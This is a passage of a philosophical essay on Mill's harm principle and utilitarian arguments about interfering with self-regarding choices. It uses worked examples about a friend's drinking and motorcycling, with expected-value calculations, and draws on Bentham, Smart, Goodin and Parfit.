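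One way out of the circle is to describe harm without mentioning rights. In The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, Ten borrows an argument from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. People are vulnerable to attack, roughly equal in strength and only moderately altruistic, and they need resources that are scarce. A lasting society therefore needs rules against violence and theft, and rules that make promises binding. On this account, harm consists mainly in breaking such rules or damaging the institutions that enforce them. This explains most of Mill's examples well. Lending would collapse if nobody had to repay debts, and drunk police officers can't enforce the rules, but a society can survive a lot of private drinking.

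The account is incomplete, because many sets of property rules would keep a society going. Ten thinks Mill would choose among them by their utility. That brings utility back in, but only to choose the general rules. Anna wouldn't need to calculate anything to see that Tom's evenings break none of them.

### When disapproval is itself a loss

So far, utilitarians can treat the line as a useful rule. Their hardest problem is that people may suffer just from knowing what someone else is doing. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff remarked that the mere presence of a meat-eater may cause a principled vegetarian as much pain as a blow to the face. If Tom's neighbours feel that way about wine, his drinking lowers their well-being too, and utilitarians are supposed to count everyone's well-being.

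This would change what Anna should do. In the original example, with 10 units at stake, a one-in-five chance that Tom would listen and a cost of 1 for the conversation, Anna had to be right three times in four to break even. Now suppose that his drinking distresses her and his neighbours by 5 units in total, and that they would be spared this if he changed. With *p* as the chance that she is right about his good, the expected effect becomes

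0.2 × [10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) + 5] − 1

which reaches zero at *p* = 0.5. If their distress came to 15 units, speaking up would break even at *p* = 0. Anna could be certain that cutting down would make Tom worse off, and other people's dislike of his drinking would still make up for it.

If Tom draws the curtains to hide his drinking, whether he still harms others depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist counts only distress that people feel, so Tom does not harm neighbours who never suspect anything. R. M. Hare identified harm with frustrating people's desires, so on his view Tom harms anyone who wants him to be sober, even if they never find out.

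Mill denies that this kind of distress counts at all. He tells of a religious bigot who, when accused of disregarding other people's religious feelings, replied that they disregarded *his* by persisting in their abominable worship. Mill sees "no parity" between a person's feeling for his own opinion and someone else's offence at his holding it, just as there is none between an owner's desire to keep a purse and a thief's desire to take it. Ten stresses that Mill doesn't consider the offence a harm, so there is nothing to weigh against freedom. A utilitarian could instead call it a small harm that freedom outweighs.

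The difference matters because small harms add up. If a practice is worth 6 units to the person who enjoys it, and each disapproving neighbour loses 0.01, then 601 neighbours outweigh it, leaving aside the costs of enforcement. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, makes the same point about persecution: however mild the majority's hatred and however severe the victims' suffering, the majority's preferences would outweigh the suffering if there were enough persecutors per victim. Hare replied that such cases are far-fetched and that ordinary moral principles aren't designed for them. But Chang also considers more ordinary cases, such as laws against homosexuality, where counting intolerant preferences might settle an otherwise close decision.

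### Can a utilitarian leave it out?

Wollheim tried to show that utilitarians may ignore distress that people feel only because they think an act is wrong. If they counted it, an act could become wrong merely because enough people felt strongly that it was, which seems absurd. So utilitarians should calculate utility as if nobody yet had any moral attitudes.

Ten has two replies. First, most of the people distressed by Tom's drinking aren't utilitarians. They may condemn it on religious grounds, for example, and their distress, like any other pain, already exists when the utilitarian calculates. Second, whether an act is wrong and whether to punish it are separate questions. Even if the neighbours' distress can't make Tom's drinking wrong, it may still be relevant to whether banning wine would do more good than harm.

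Wollheim also argued that a moral view with no utilitarian reason behind it is really a personal preference, and that personal preferences concern only one's own life. If so, the neighbours would be mistaken to think that Tom's conduct caused their pain. Ten answers that people clearly have preferences about what others do. Mill himself wrote of disliking a person who offends us by smoking tobacco.

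Wollheim's exclusion is also odd because it rules out distress that comes from thinking an act wrong, but not immediate disgust. A neighbour who felt sick at the thought of wine and couldn't say why would have a claim that a teetotaller with a considered moral objection lacked.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin instead separated personal preferences, about what one will have or do oneself, from external preferences, about what others will have or do. He wanted governments to count only the personal ones. Suppose 40 people want a swimming pool, 50 want a theatre, and 20 would use neither but think theatres immoral. The theatre wins by 50 to 40 if only personal preferences count, but the pool wins by 60 to 50 if all preferences count equally. Dworkin called the second method a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit from other people's preferences as well as their own.

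But Ten notes that nobody in this example counts twice, since the 20 objectors have one preference each. Hart argued that leaving them out would be closer to undercounting. Ten adds a case in which the exclusion seems unfair. Some parents would mildly prefer a theatre for themselves but care much more that their children should be able to swim. Dworkin would ignore this stronger preference and count only the one for the theatre.

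Dworkin had a better argument about political preferences. A Nazi wants Jews to have less because of who they are, while utilitarianism holds that everyone's preferences have equal weight. Dworkin thought these views contradict each other, so a utilitarian can't remain neutral about the Nazi's preference. Chang agrees that such preferences shouldn't count but finds no strict contradiction in counting them. A utilitarian can think a theory false, try to talk people out of it, and still count their satisfaction or disappointment in the meantime.

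Harsanyi at first excluded only preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. This excludes the preference of a neighbour who would enjoy seeing Tom humiliated, but not that of a neighbour who sincerely worries about Tom's soul. Bentham attributed even Louis XIV's persecutions to kindness. Harsanyi later endorsed excluding all external preferences, including benevolent ones. But that also excludes Tom's mother's wish that he be well, and Mill thought Tom owed her feelings some consideration.

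Chang defends a version of the broad exclusion by appealing to equal concern and respect for everyone. This version still counts moral views that concern a person's own life, so it gives weight to a teetotaller's wish to keep wine out of his own house, but not out of Tom's. Chang acknowledges that making a theory depend on the source of satisfaction, and not only the amount, means it is no longer utilitarian as Sen uses the term. Ten similarly concludes that Mill departed from utilitarianism by refusing to count society's "likings and dislikings" as reasons for interference.

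Utilitarians can keep their theory intact by counting other people's distress but adopting a rule against acting on it. Ten describes an argument of this kind by Rolf Sartorius. Applied to self-regarding choices, the argument is that most interference does harm, some does good, and attempts to tell which is which usually fail. An absolute ban on interference may then produce better results than case-by-case judgement, even though it forbids some interference that would have helped. Sartorius thought there were a few reliable exceptions, such as motorcycle helmet laws, and doubted that other people's distress would make much difference.

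Ten thinks he may have underestimated how strong such feelings can be. Stephen also counted them, along with the pleasure people take in seeing wrongdoers suffer, which Bentham had included in his list of pleasures. Stephen concluded that the law could punish gross vice with exemplary severity.

Counting distress may also increase it. If neighbours could get a habit banned by being upset enough, they would have a reason to dwell on it and recruit others, and less reason to get used to it. This supports a policy of ignoring distress about other people's private choices, even though the distress is real. Hare makes a related argument, to which Chang objects that a minority's safety shouldn't depend on whether the majority's feelings can change. Anyone who wants a guarantee should agree with Chang, but the utilitarian argument for deference offers only a presumption.

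The same reasoning allows Tom to consider his mother's grief. Her grief depends on what happens to him, so it would ease if his check-up went well, and few people are close enough to him to feel it. By contrast, any number of strangers can be disgusted by his drinking, even without evidence that it harms him.

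## Whether to voice criticism, and in what form

Even if Anna discounts her own and the neighbours' dislike of drinking, she still believes that Tom would be better off drinking less wine. Her belief alone does him no harm, but telling him about it is an act that affects him, and a utilitarian has to judge it like any other act, by whether it makes anyone's life go better.

### True criticisms that do harm

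In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) separates the question of whether an act was right from the question of whether to praise or blame it, a distinction he took from Sidgwick. He thinks the second depends on what the praise or blame will achieve. In his example, a man dives into a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938 to save a drowning man, who is Adolf Hitler. Smart thinks the rescue was wrong because of its consequences. But he thinks a utilitarian who knew all this should still praise the rescuer, since praise encourages courage and kindness, which usually do good.

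A choice can be bad for someone even when others ought not to criticize it. For example, wine may be bad for Tom, but if he already knows this and won't change, Anna's telling him so only adds an unpleasant conversation to the harm he already suffers.

Sidgwick argues in *Methods of Ethics* that a utilitarian morality is "essentially self-limiting." Remorse and other people's disapproval are pains, and utilitarians want less pain, so such a morality tells people not to enforce rules by social penalties where the gain in happiness would be small or doubtful. Sidgwick doesn't mention self-regarding choices at this point, but they fit the description well.

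He thought that praise could still be useful there. People naturally compare each other with an average standard, and they seem to need both praise and blame to behave as well as they do. So we may admire conduct above the average even in areas where condemning conduct below it would do no good. Anna could say nothing about the bottles, but tell Tom how well he looked when he had gone a fortnight without wine.

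Judging praise only by its effects risks excusing flattery, such as Anna telling Tom that his drinking is charming. A friend who says whatever will please or improve him soon stops being worth consulting, and Tom would lose her advice just when he needed an honest opinion. Anna can usually avoid both hurting and flattering him by keeping quiet.

### Mill's ladder of responses

Mill allows us to judge how others run their own lives, though many people believe he forbids it. He anticipated this reading and called it a great misunderstanding to see his doctrine as one of "selfish indifference". He wanted people to make far more effort for one another's good, but without "whips and scourges", literal or metaphorical. He ranked the self-regarding virtues second only to the social ones, "if even second".

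*On Liberty* describes a range of responses to someone who harms only himself. They form a rough ladder:

| Response | Mill's view |
|---|---|
| Thinking him foolish | Unavoidable, and proper if the folly is great enough; extreme cases deserve contempt |
| Telling him so | A service to him, which people should perform more often |
| Urging him to change | Allowed, even if he doesn't want to hear it |
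| Avoiding his company | Allowed, but "not to parade the avoidance" |
| Warning others about him | Allowed, and perhaps a duty, if he is likely to be a bad influence on them |
| Punishing him by opinion or law | Forbidden |

Mill also lets people handing out optional favours choose others over a person who harms himself, except when the favour would help him improve. On this view, Anna could lend her holiday cottage to someone more sober than Tom, but she shouldn't refuse Tom a lift to a clinic.

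Mill accepts that even the permitted responses can amount to "very severe penalties" for faults that concern only the person himself. He calls these penalties natural because they follow from the faults themselves and nobody inflicts them to punish him. If Tom becomes dull company after the second glass, people will stop visiting in the evenings, and he can't demand that they come. Mill makes an exception for someone who has earned other people's goodwill by treating them exceptionally well. If Tom nursed Anna through a long illness, he would have a claim on her kindness despite his drinking.

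Mill thinks we may pity or even dislike a man who spoils his own life, but we should not feel anger or resentment toward him. The man already suffers the full consequences of his mistake, or soon will, so we have no reason to add to them. If we do anything, we should show him how to avoid or repair the damage.

Mill wanted more frankness because of the natural penalties. People will think less of Tom whether or not they tell him, and he would presumably prefer to keep their good opinion, so warning him is a service, like warning him about any other unpleasant consequence. Mill regretted that politeness made such warnings rare, and wished that one person could honestly tell another that he was at fault "without being considered unmannerly or presuming". If colleagues quietly stop inviting Tom to things and nobody tells him why, he suffers the penalty without a chance to avoid it.

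Frank criticism is also part of Mill's account of how people come to know things. Jacobson (2000) argues in *Mill on Liberty, Speech, and the Free Society* that Mill saw discussion as part of thinking, because people can rely on their opinions only if they keep correcting them against other people's. Tom has better grounds for confidence in how he spends his evenings if someone has argued with him about it.

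Jacobson reads Mill as protecting the expression of every opinion, including harmful ones, and as placing it in the same sphere of liberty as thought. So the principle that leaves Tom free to drink also lets Anna call him a fool for it. The limit depends on the circumstances. In Mill's example, a newspaper may say that corn-dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish a man who says it to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house, because there it amounts to instigating an attack. Anna may say over lunch that Tom drinks too much, but calling on everyone at his office party to shun him would be closer to instigation.

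None of this tells Anna whether she *should* speak. She may be perfectly free to make a remark that does nothing but harm.

### When many people keep their distance

Mill's ladder depends on the difference between avoiding someone and punishing them. One person can usually keep to that difference. Suppose, though, that Tom has lunch with five colleagues, who stop joining him one by one because they find his talk about wine tedious. Over the year, he loses half a unit of well-being from each of the first four departures and 5 units from the fifth, because he then eats alone. He loses 7 units in total, more than the 4 he loses on balance from the wine, even though each colleague only chose other company.

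The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whose argument Schramme discusses in *Properly a Subject of Contempt*, sees a conflict within Mill's aims. Social coercion can consist of many acts, such as avoiding someone, that each person has a right to perform. If we restrict those acts, we limit the liberty of the people who perform them, but if we permit them all, their combined effect may be to coerce the person Mill wanted to protect. Waldron doubts that Mill can separate this harmful pressure from the valuable exchange of opinions about how to live.

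Joseph Hamburger, a more hostile reader, thought the distinction had no substance, since shaming and contempt feel coercive to the person who receives them. Tom can't tell whether a colleague stayed away out of boredom or to teach him a lesson, and he may well assume the worse motive.

Riley defends the distinction. As Schramme reports his view, natural penalties are by-products of everyone's equal right to avoid what they dislike, and a person who knows about them and continues anyway has implicitly consented to them. The point about equal rights is good, because Tom has no right to his colleagues' company. But the appeal to consent would apply to fines too, since by the same reasoning a man who kept drinking despite a fine would have consented to it. Schramme adds that people have some control over their distaste and contempt, so they can't excuse every display of them as a by-product.

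Mill's distinction between avoiding someone and punishing him might still help a utilitarian predict how much harm is likely to follow. Even if the first missed lunch hurts Tom equally in both cases, people who avoid him for their own comfort have no reason to go further once they are comfortable. Those who want to punish him have a reason to continue until he gives in, and to recruit others if he doesn't. The colleagues could check their motives by asking whether they would be pleased to hear that Tom had found other company, since anyone who wanted him to suffer would be disappointed.

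That test doesn't account for how many colleagues leave. Smart, following the philosopher A. K. Stout, separates two versions of the question "what if everyone did the same?" One asks whether an act will cause others to copy it, and the other asks what would happen if everyone did it, whether or not anyone will. Smart thinks that only the first should matter to a utilitarian who judges individual acts. The first colleague to leave should then consider whether the rest will follow, and the last should notice that leaving now harms Tom ten times as much as it did at the start. The colleagues can therefore see the problem before all five have left.

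Schramme himself is more favourable to natural penalties. People often disagree about whether a kind of conduct is anyone else's business, and Schramme thinks showing disapproval is one way they settle it. Unlike someone who is coerced, the target of disapproval can answer back, even with contempt, and tell the critic to mind their own business.

This describes an argument between Tom and Anna well enough, but it fits badly with one of Schramme's own examples. An American woman posed for a photograph making an obscene gesture at a sign asking for respect at a military cemetery. After the picture appeared on Facebook, a large number of people condemned her fiercely in public. Schramme accepts that this came close to coercive punishment. She could have answered one critic, or perhaps ten, but she could not have held a conversation with so many people.

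How easily someone can reply to criticism also depends on what is being criticised. The philosopher Stephen Darwall warns that contempt can reduce a whole person to a few despised characteristics. Tom can discuss whether his third glass is worth the bad night that follows, but he would find it much harder to answer a colleague who had decided he was simply a drunk.

### Bentham on the cost of punishing imprudence

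Bentham's claim that punishing drunkenness would produce a thousand times more evil than drunkenness itself may sound like rhetoric, but *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* has an argument for it. He calls a punishment unprofitable when it does more harm than the offence, and he counts four kinds of harm:

- **Coercion:** people have to give up something they wanted to do.
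- **Apprehension:** people fear punishment, including some who have done nothing harmful but worry that the law might catch them.
- **Sufferance:** those whom the law catches suffer the punishment itself.
- **Derivative evils:** their families and others close to them suffer too.

These harms are especially great when an offence is hard to detect. Bentham points out that the less certain a punishment is, the more severe it must be to deter anyone. Suppose the law caught one private drinker in a hundred, and that Tom gets 6 units of enjoyment from his wine and ignores the damage to his health. The penalty would then have to be at least 600 units to deter him. Drinkers who carried on would lose an average of 6 units each in punishment, while each one who stopped would be 4 units better off. The law would have to deter more than 60% of drinkers to do more good than harm, even leaving out the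 fear and the effect on families.

Bentham doubted that punishment would deter so many drinkers, because people with a strong motive tend to think they won't get caught. If it fails to deter them, society suffers the harm of the punishment as well as the harm of the drinking. Catching more drinkers would require evidence from inside their homes, so husbands and wives would have to inform on each other. Bentham thought the search for this evidence would spread "dismay through every family".

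He also thought that the rules of prudence need less support from the law than any other part of morality. People already want to be happy, he argued, so if they damage their own happiness, they must have overlooked something or got their facts wrong. If he is right, they need information rather than a fine. His argument doesn't account for the many people who know exactly what a habit is doing to them and still can't stop, though punishment wouldn't necessarily cure them either.

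Bentham left harm to oneself to private ethics, but his reasoning counts against private punishment too. To punish Tom for drinking, his colleagues would have to find out what he drinks at home, and they might start suspecting anyone who came in looking tired. They would also have to agree on how much is too much. Bentham noted that legislators mostly avoid punishing rudeness and ingratitude because they can't define them precisely enough to protect the innocent, and people who punish through gossip define offences even less precisely.

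He would have allowed the law to apply "slight censure" only in notorious cases. He argued that when everybody already knows about someone's drinking, nobody has to spy on the drinker, and a mild penalty does little harm.

### Working out whether to speak

Suppose that Anna's friend Ruth has decided to take up motorcycling. Ruth lives alone, and Anna's only worry is that she will get hurt. Whether Anna should say so depends on six quantities (some of the letters had other meanings in earlier formulas):

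- *m* is the chance that Ruth's choice is a mistake.
- *c* is the chance that criticism corrects it, if it is one.
- *G* is what Ruth gains if it does.
- *d* is the chance that criticism talks her out of the choice, if it is a good one.
- *L* is what she then loses.
- *h* is the hurt that the criticism causes in any case.

The expected effect of speaking is

*m* × *c* × *G* − (1 − *m*) × *d* × *L* − *h*

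The earlier formula for Tom used the same probability that he would listen whether or not Anna was right. This one uses two probabilities, because good advice should be more likely to change a mistaken decision than a sound one. If Ruth has already taken the accident figures into account, she shouldn't change her mind when Anna shows them to her.

With invented numbers, say there is a 40% chance that motorcycling is a mistake for Ruth. Giving it up would then gain her 100 units on average, because she would avoid a risk of serious injury. If it isn't a mistake, giving it up would cost her 50 units of pleasure and freedom. Anna announces, unasked, that only an idiot would ride one of those things. This has a 5% chance of changing Ruth's mind either way, and it hurts her by 3:

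0.4 × 0.05 × 100 − 0.6 × 0.05 × 50 − 3 = 2 − 1.5 − 3 = −2.5

Now suppose that Ruth asks Anna what she thinks. Anna's advice has a 20% chance of correcting a mistake and hurts by only 0.5, and the other numbers stay the same:

0.4 × 0.2 × 100 − 0.6 × 0.05 × 50 − 0.5 = 8 − 1.5 − 0.5 = +6

Anna's opinion of motorcycling is the same in both cases, and so is her chance of being right. The table adds two variations, and shows how likely a mistake would have to be for each kind of criticism to break even:

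| Form of criticism | *c* | *d* | *h* | Effect | Break-even *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt, unasked | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 | −2.5 | 73% |
| Gentle, unasked | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 | 40% |
| Requested | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | +6 | 13% |
| Requested, and equally persuasive when wrong | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +1.5 | 35% |

In the gentle case, tact removes most of the hurt but only brings the total to zero. *h* would fall in the same way if manners changed as Mill wished and nobody took offence at an honest remark. Most of the improvement from −2.5 to +6 comes from Ruth's readiness to listen, which Anna can't create by being polite.

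The last row shows a risk of giving advice to friends who ask for it. If Ruth trusts Anna so much that she follows bad advice as readily as good, three-quarters of the benefit disappears, and Anna has more reason to be careful about what she says than she had when Ruth was ignoring her.

Pressure can also backfire. *Digging in your heels*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes someone who hesitates to do something unpleasant but necessary, such as apologise, and who resists once an onlooker starts pushing them to do it. Mill saw the same reaction on a larger scale in the fashion for coarse living under Charles II, which followed the severity of the Puritans. If Anna's bluntness made Ruth 5 percentage points *less* likely to give up the idea, whether or not it was a mistake, *c* and *d* would both be −0.05 and the total would be −3.5.

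Anna should also find out who has already warned Ruth. If her mother, sister and doctor have all told her about the dangers, a fourth warning will probably change nothing. *c* and *d* are then close to zero, so the formula contains little besides the hurt.

Anna might do better to stop asking whether Ruth should ride at all. Suppose an advanced riding course would make Ruth 10 units better off through greater safety, whether or not taking up motorcycling was a mistake. If suggesting the course had a 30% chance of success and caused 0.5 units of hurt, it would be worth 2.5 units. This calculation doesn't include *m*, so Anna wouldn't have to know how much Ruth enjoys riding, which is what she is least likely to judge well.

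### A general rule against blame

The formula is only as accurate as the estimates put into it. Anna is terrified of motorcycles and, like the outsiders in the experiments, may assume that other people's preferences are closer to hers than they are. If she puts the chance of a mistake at 80% when it is really 40%, she will calculate that her blunt remark is worth +0.5 and make it, when it is really worth −2.5.

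Utilitarians recommend rules of thumb partly because calculation is prone to error, and Smart points out that the errors are likely to be biased when the person calculating has an interest in the answer. For example, an unhappily married man considering divorce will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children, so he is more likely to get the right answer by following the usual rule. Anna is in a similar position with Tom if she misses the evenings they used to spend together.

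How much a rule against blaming people for self-regarding choices helps depends on how well people can spot the exceptions. Suppose someone is tempted to blame a friend for such a choice on 100 occasions. Blame would do 6 units of good on each of 10 occasions and 2.5 units of harm on each of the other 90. A person who follows the rule and never blames anyone scores zero. Someone who judges each case and is right 80% of the time will speak on 8 of the good occasions and 18 of the bad ones, scoring +3. At 70% accuracy, they will speak on 7 good occasions and 27 bad ones, scoring −25.5. Perfect judgement would score +60, so following the rule means missing some chances to do good, but only people with unusually good judgement would do noticeably better without it.

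A rule also has effects that don't appear in any single case. Tom can tell Anna how much he really drinks if he knows she won't blame him, but if he expects a lecture, he will hide the bottles, and any advice she gives will rest on worse information. For the same reason, the rule should forbid blame but allow advice he has asked for and facts he doesn't know.

The standard objection is Smart's. He supposes that a rule gives the best results in 99% of cases. If we are completely confident in our calculation that this case is one of the other 1%, he asks why we should obey the rule and cause avoidable misery. He calls obeying it in such a case "superstitious rule-worship".

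Mill compared moral rules to the nautical almanac, which saves sailors from doing astronomy at sea. Smart changes the example so that the almanac is right only 99% of the time, while a long calculation from the original data always gives the ship's true position. A navigator who did the calculation, was sure of it, and still steered by the almanac would be foolish. But Smart adds that the navigator might sensibly stick to the almanac if a slip in the calculation were likely enough.

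The objection is therefore strongest against what Smart calls restricted utilitarianism, on which an act's rightness depends on whether it follows the rule. Anna can instead treat the rule against blame as a rule of thumb, and break it when she has good evidence that a case is exceptional. She will never have the complete confidence that Smart assumes in his example, because she can't be certain how much Ruth will enjoy riding or how Ruth will react to criticism.

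The people most eager to find exceptions are often those who most need the rule. A strong feeling that this case is different shouldn't count for much. Evidence about the other person is a better reason to make an exception. For example, Ruth may have told Anna that she gave up smoking only because her brother was brutally rude about it, and that she was grateful to him afterwards.

If Anna did break the rule and it worked, their friends might still be right to tell her off. Smart describes a man who secretly breaks a promise to a dying friend and gives the friend's money to a hospital instead of a jockey club. Smart thinks the man acts rightly, and that anyone who finds out would also be right to condemn him, because it is generally useful for people to keep promises. Even if Ruth were safer without the motorcycle and glad that Anna had spoken, it could still be a good idea to discourage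 Anna from doing the same to everyone else.

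## When a person's own judgement should not settle the matter

The utilitarian case for deferring to Tom depends on his being a better judge of his own good than Anna is. Sometimes there is a known reason to expect a person to judge badly, but an outsider's judgement should prevail only if the outsider can judge better. According to Goodin, people predictably misjudge their own interests in choices that involve "adaptive preferences", probabilities or the further future. Mill had already made exceptions for children, people acting in ignorance and adults in no state to think.

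### Children and adults who cannot decide

A four-year-old who wants to live on sweets can't yet weigh their taste against a toothache next year. More information won't help her because she can't use it, so a parent has to decide. Dementia or delirium can leave an adult in the same position.

Outsiders may wrongly treat any choice they dislike as proof that the chooser can't think. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 has a test meant to prevent this. People lack capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. An unwise decision alone doesn't show that someone lacks capacity. The test also applies to one decision at a time, so a woman who can't manage her investments may still be able to choose where to live.

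A person's capacity to decide can change within a day. Tom weighs his choices well at lunchtime, but perhaps not at eleven at night after a bottle of wine. If he then reaches for a second bottle, Anna has good reason to give more weight to what he thought at lunch. Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, notes that generally competent people sometimes think in the ways typical of the incompetent. Capacity is harder to assess in some conditions, such as eating disorders, because a patient may know all the facts and still be unable to weigh them.

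### Mill's unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time for anyone to warn him. A passer-by may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one wants, and "he does not desire to fall into the river". The man's mistake is about the bridge rather than his own good. If the bridge is merely risky and he can think clearly, Mill would have people warn him and then let him cross, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk.

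An outsider can therefore test for ignorance by supplying the missing fact. If the man turns back, he didn't know about the bridge. If he replies that he already knew but his daughter is on the other side, he wasn't acting out of ignorance.

Conly imagines a man about to swallow anti-freeze that he takes for a sports drink. She would grab his arm even if he had heard the warning and refused to believe it. This still seems right, because he doesn't want to drink anti-freeze. Her harder cases are people who "sort of know" the facts, such as motorcyclists who accept that riding without a helmet is dangerous but don't vividly imagine life after a crash. But one can say this about anybody who ignores advice. It would be better evidence of a failure of imagination if riders started wearing helmets after visiting an injured friend in hospital, since the visit gives them no new statistics.

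Even when people lack information, a warning may mostly influence the wrong people. In *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022) had people choose between sugary and sugar-free drinks, and sent about a fifth of them a drink they had chosen. Warning and nutrition labels reduced what people would pay for the sugary drinks by an average of $0.43 per 12-pack. But a label with graphic pictures had almost three times as much effect on everyone else as on people who said they "definitely" drank more than they should. The average participant would have paid about $1 to avoid the pictures, and about $2 to get a plain nutrition label. So Anna shouldn't assume that the most alarming version of a fact is the most useful.

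### Pressure from other people

Ruth might be taking up motorcycling because her boyfriend has threatened to throw her out unless she rides with him. Her decision then mostly reflects her fear of losing her home, and Anna can infer little from it about what Ruth thinks is good for her. It would be different if he merely praised motorcycles, since Ruth could disagree with him without serious consequences.

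Anna could look for signs of pressure by asking Ruth about the motorcycle when the man who may be pressuring her isn't there, and by seeing whether she is still keen after a week at her sister's. If Anna finds a threat, the natural response is to remove it, perhaps by offering Ruth a spare room, and then leave the decision to her. If Ruth still wants the motorcycle, Anna can no longer object that somebody else chose it.

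### Trying to stop and failing

Goodin's most persuasive example is smoking. Economists usually infer what people want from what they buy. But someone who buys another packet after trying five times to give up has shown signs of wanting to stop as well as wanting to smoke. Goodin cites a World Health Organization definition of addiction as trying to stop consuming something and being unable to. He thinks the failed attempts are better evidence of a smoker's deeper preferences than the purchases.

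Outsiders can observe attempts to quit, which makes them more useful evidence than guesses about what smokers would want if they were wiser. But they aren't conclusive, since a man may try to quit only because his wife keeps asking him to. Goodin also argues that weak-willed people revise their opinions to match their behaviour, so a smoker who fails to quit may decide that he never really wanted to. This surely happens, but it is a risky argument for an outsider to use, because nothing a smoker could say would count against it. The outsider could take a smoker's wish to stop as confirmation and dismiss a smoker's claim to be happy as an attempt to save face.

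The evidence supports helping people to stop smoking. Goodin thinks it should also guide officials deciding how to discourage future generations from starting. That is easier to justify because people who have never smoked have no habit to lose. None of this applies to Tom, who goes without wine for a fortnight and hardly misses it.

### Present bias and the choice between two judgements

Present bias can explain some failures of will. Take a treat that is worth 8 units of well-being on the day and costs 10 units later, and a man who multiplies everything that isn't happening today by 0.7:

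| When he decides | Pleasure, as he counts it | Cost, as he counts it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day | 8 | 10 × 0.7 = 7 | Has the treat |
| In advance | 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 | 10 × 0.7 = 7 | Goes without |

He learns nothing new between the two decisions, and neither the treat nor the harm it would do him has changed. He reverses his choice only because the pleasure has become immediate. If he has the treat, he ends up 2 units worse off, counting both the pleasure and the harm in full.

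*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a standard of welfare on which, roughly, one option is better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If a man chooses in advance to go without a treat but later chooses to buy it, neither option counts as better for him. Anyone who says that the plan is what he really wants, and that the purchase is a lapse, needs a further reason.

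A person who plans to eat less at a birthday dinner is calmer when he makes the plan than at the dinner, and he may agree with it again afterwards, when he is living with the consequences. But his earlier judgement isn't always better informed. At the dinner he can smell the food and knows how hungry he is, while in planning he can easily think of the meal as a number of calories and forget that it is also an evening with friends.

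People who restrict themselves provide better evidence. In advance, the man values going without the treat at 7 − 5.6 = 1.4 units, so he would give up as much as that to put it out of his reach. In *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019), a person who foresees her lack of self-control may even prefer to face a tax that lowers her payoff whenever she finishes a task, because it makes finishing too early less tempting. Someone who expects no such problem would never want the tax. But not wanting a restriction doesn't show that a person has self-control, since people who don't foresee their lapses won't give up anything for protection either.

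Outsiders can also mistake other choices for this kind of self-restraint. *Private Paternalism the Commitment Puzzle and Model Free Equilibrium* (2018) quotes Clark's argument that workers in the Industrial Revolution "effectively hired the capitalists to discipline and coerce them". Some may have, but people also took factory jobs because they needed the wages, so accepting a strict employer doesn't show that a person wanted strictness.

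The case is clearer when a person asks to be restrained. Tom might ask Anna to keep his wine at her flat and give him a bottle only if he asks a day ahead. He could still have the wine whenever his calmer judgement favoured it, and Anna wouldn't have to decide what was good for him.

### Misjudged chances

Goodin worries most about the belief that "it will never happen to me". Ruth might put her chance of a serious motorcycle injury at 1% when it is 3%. If the injury would lower her welfare by 1,000 units, her expected loss is 30, but she counts only 10. Her mistake affects her decision if riding is worth 20 units to her, but not if it is worth 40, because she would then ride even if she knew the true risk. Anna can look for the error by asking Ruth to estimate her risk and comparing the estimate with the injury rate for similar riders, though Ruth may have good reason to think she rides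 more carefully than most.

People sometimes overestimate the danger. Kalamov (2021), in *Evaluating Marginal Internalities*, cites research in which smokers overestimated their risk of lung cancer but underestimated how deadly it is. Other research cited there found that people overestimated their risks of heart disease and diabetes. Correcting overestimates could make some people less careful, and an outsider who wants to correct errors, not just reduce risk-taking, has to accept that result.

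The obvious response is to give Ruth the right figure, preferably in a form people can use. Three riders in every hundred may mean more to her than a percentage. Stronger measures require evidence that she can't understand the figure, and disagreement about whether the pleasure is worth the risk isn't such evidence.

### The far future and Parfit's later selves

Some people consistently neglect the distant future. If Tom gives everything 5% less weight for each year of delay, 10 units of harm thirty years from now count for about 2.1 today. He will accept that harm for 3 units of pleasure now, and he would make the same choice if he planned a month ahead. Anna therefore can't appeal to an earlier, more patient judgement of his, as she could with the man with the treat.

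Goodin attributes much of this neglect to a failure of imagination, since people find it very hard to identify with the pensioners they will become. If this is true of Tom, his choices should change when the future becomes more vivid to him, for example after he spends a week caring for an uncle with liver disease. If they don't change, he may care less about his old age.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit argued that caring less might not be irrational, but that acting on it could be morally wrong. His example is a boy who starts smoking, knowing but hardly caring that it may make him suffer greatly fifty years later. The argument goes roughly as follows:

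1. What matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and traits of character.
2. Connection comes in degrees, and the boy may have little of it with the man he will be in fifty years.
3. His attitude to that man is therefore somewhat like an attitude to another person.
4. It is wrong to impose great suffering on another person for a small benefit to oneself.
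5. So it is wrong, for much the same reason, to impose it on one's distant later self.

A utilitarian total doesn't change, because it already included the old man's suffering, but the argument for deference does, because it assumed that the choice affects nobody else. Mill's claim that imprudence isn't immoral is also harder to defend if the victim never agreed to the harm. In a footnote, Goodin applies similar reasoning to the best-judge principle, arguing that if the old man isn't really "you", there is no reason to let you judge his interests for him.

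But if Tom's later self is like another person, that person also receives a great deal from Tom, including his flat, his savings and his friends. It would be odd to count the liver damage as harm to someone else without also counting the pension contributions as charity. We would have to consider whether Tom treats his later self badly overall, and he may not.

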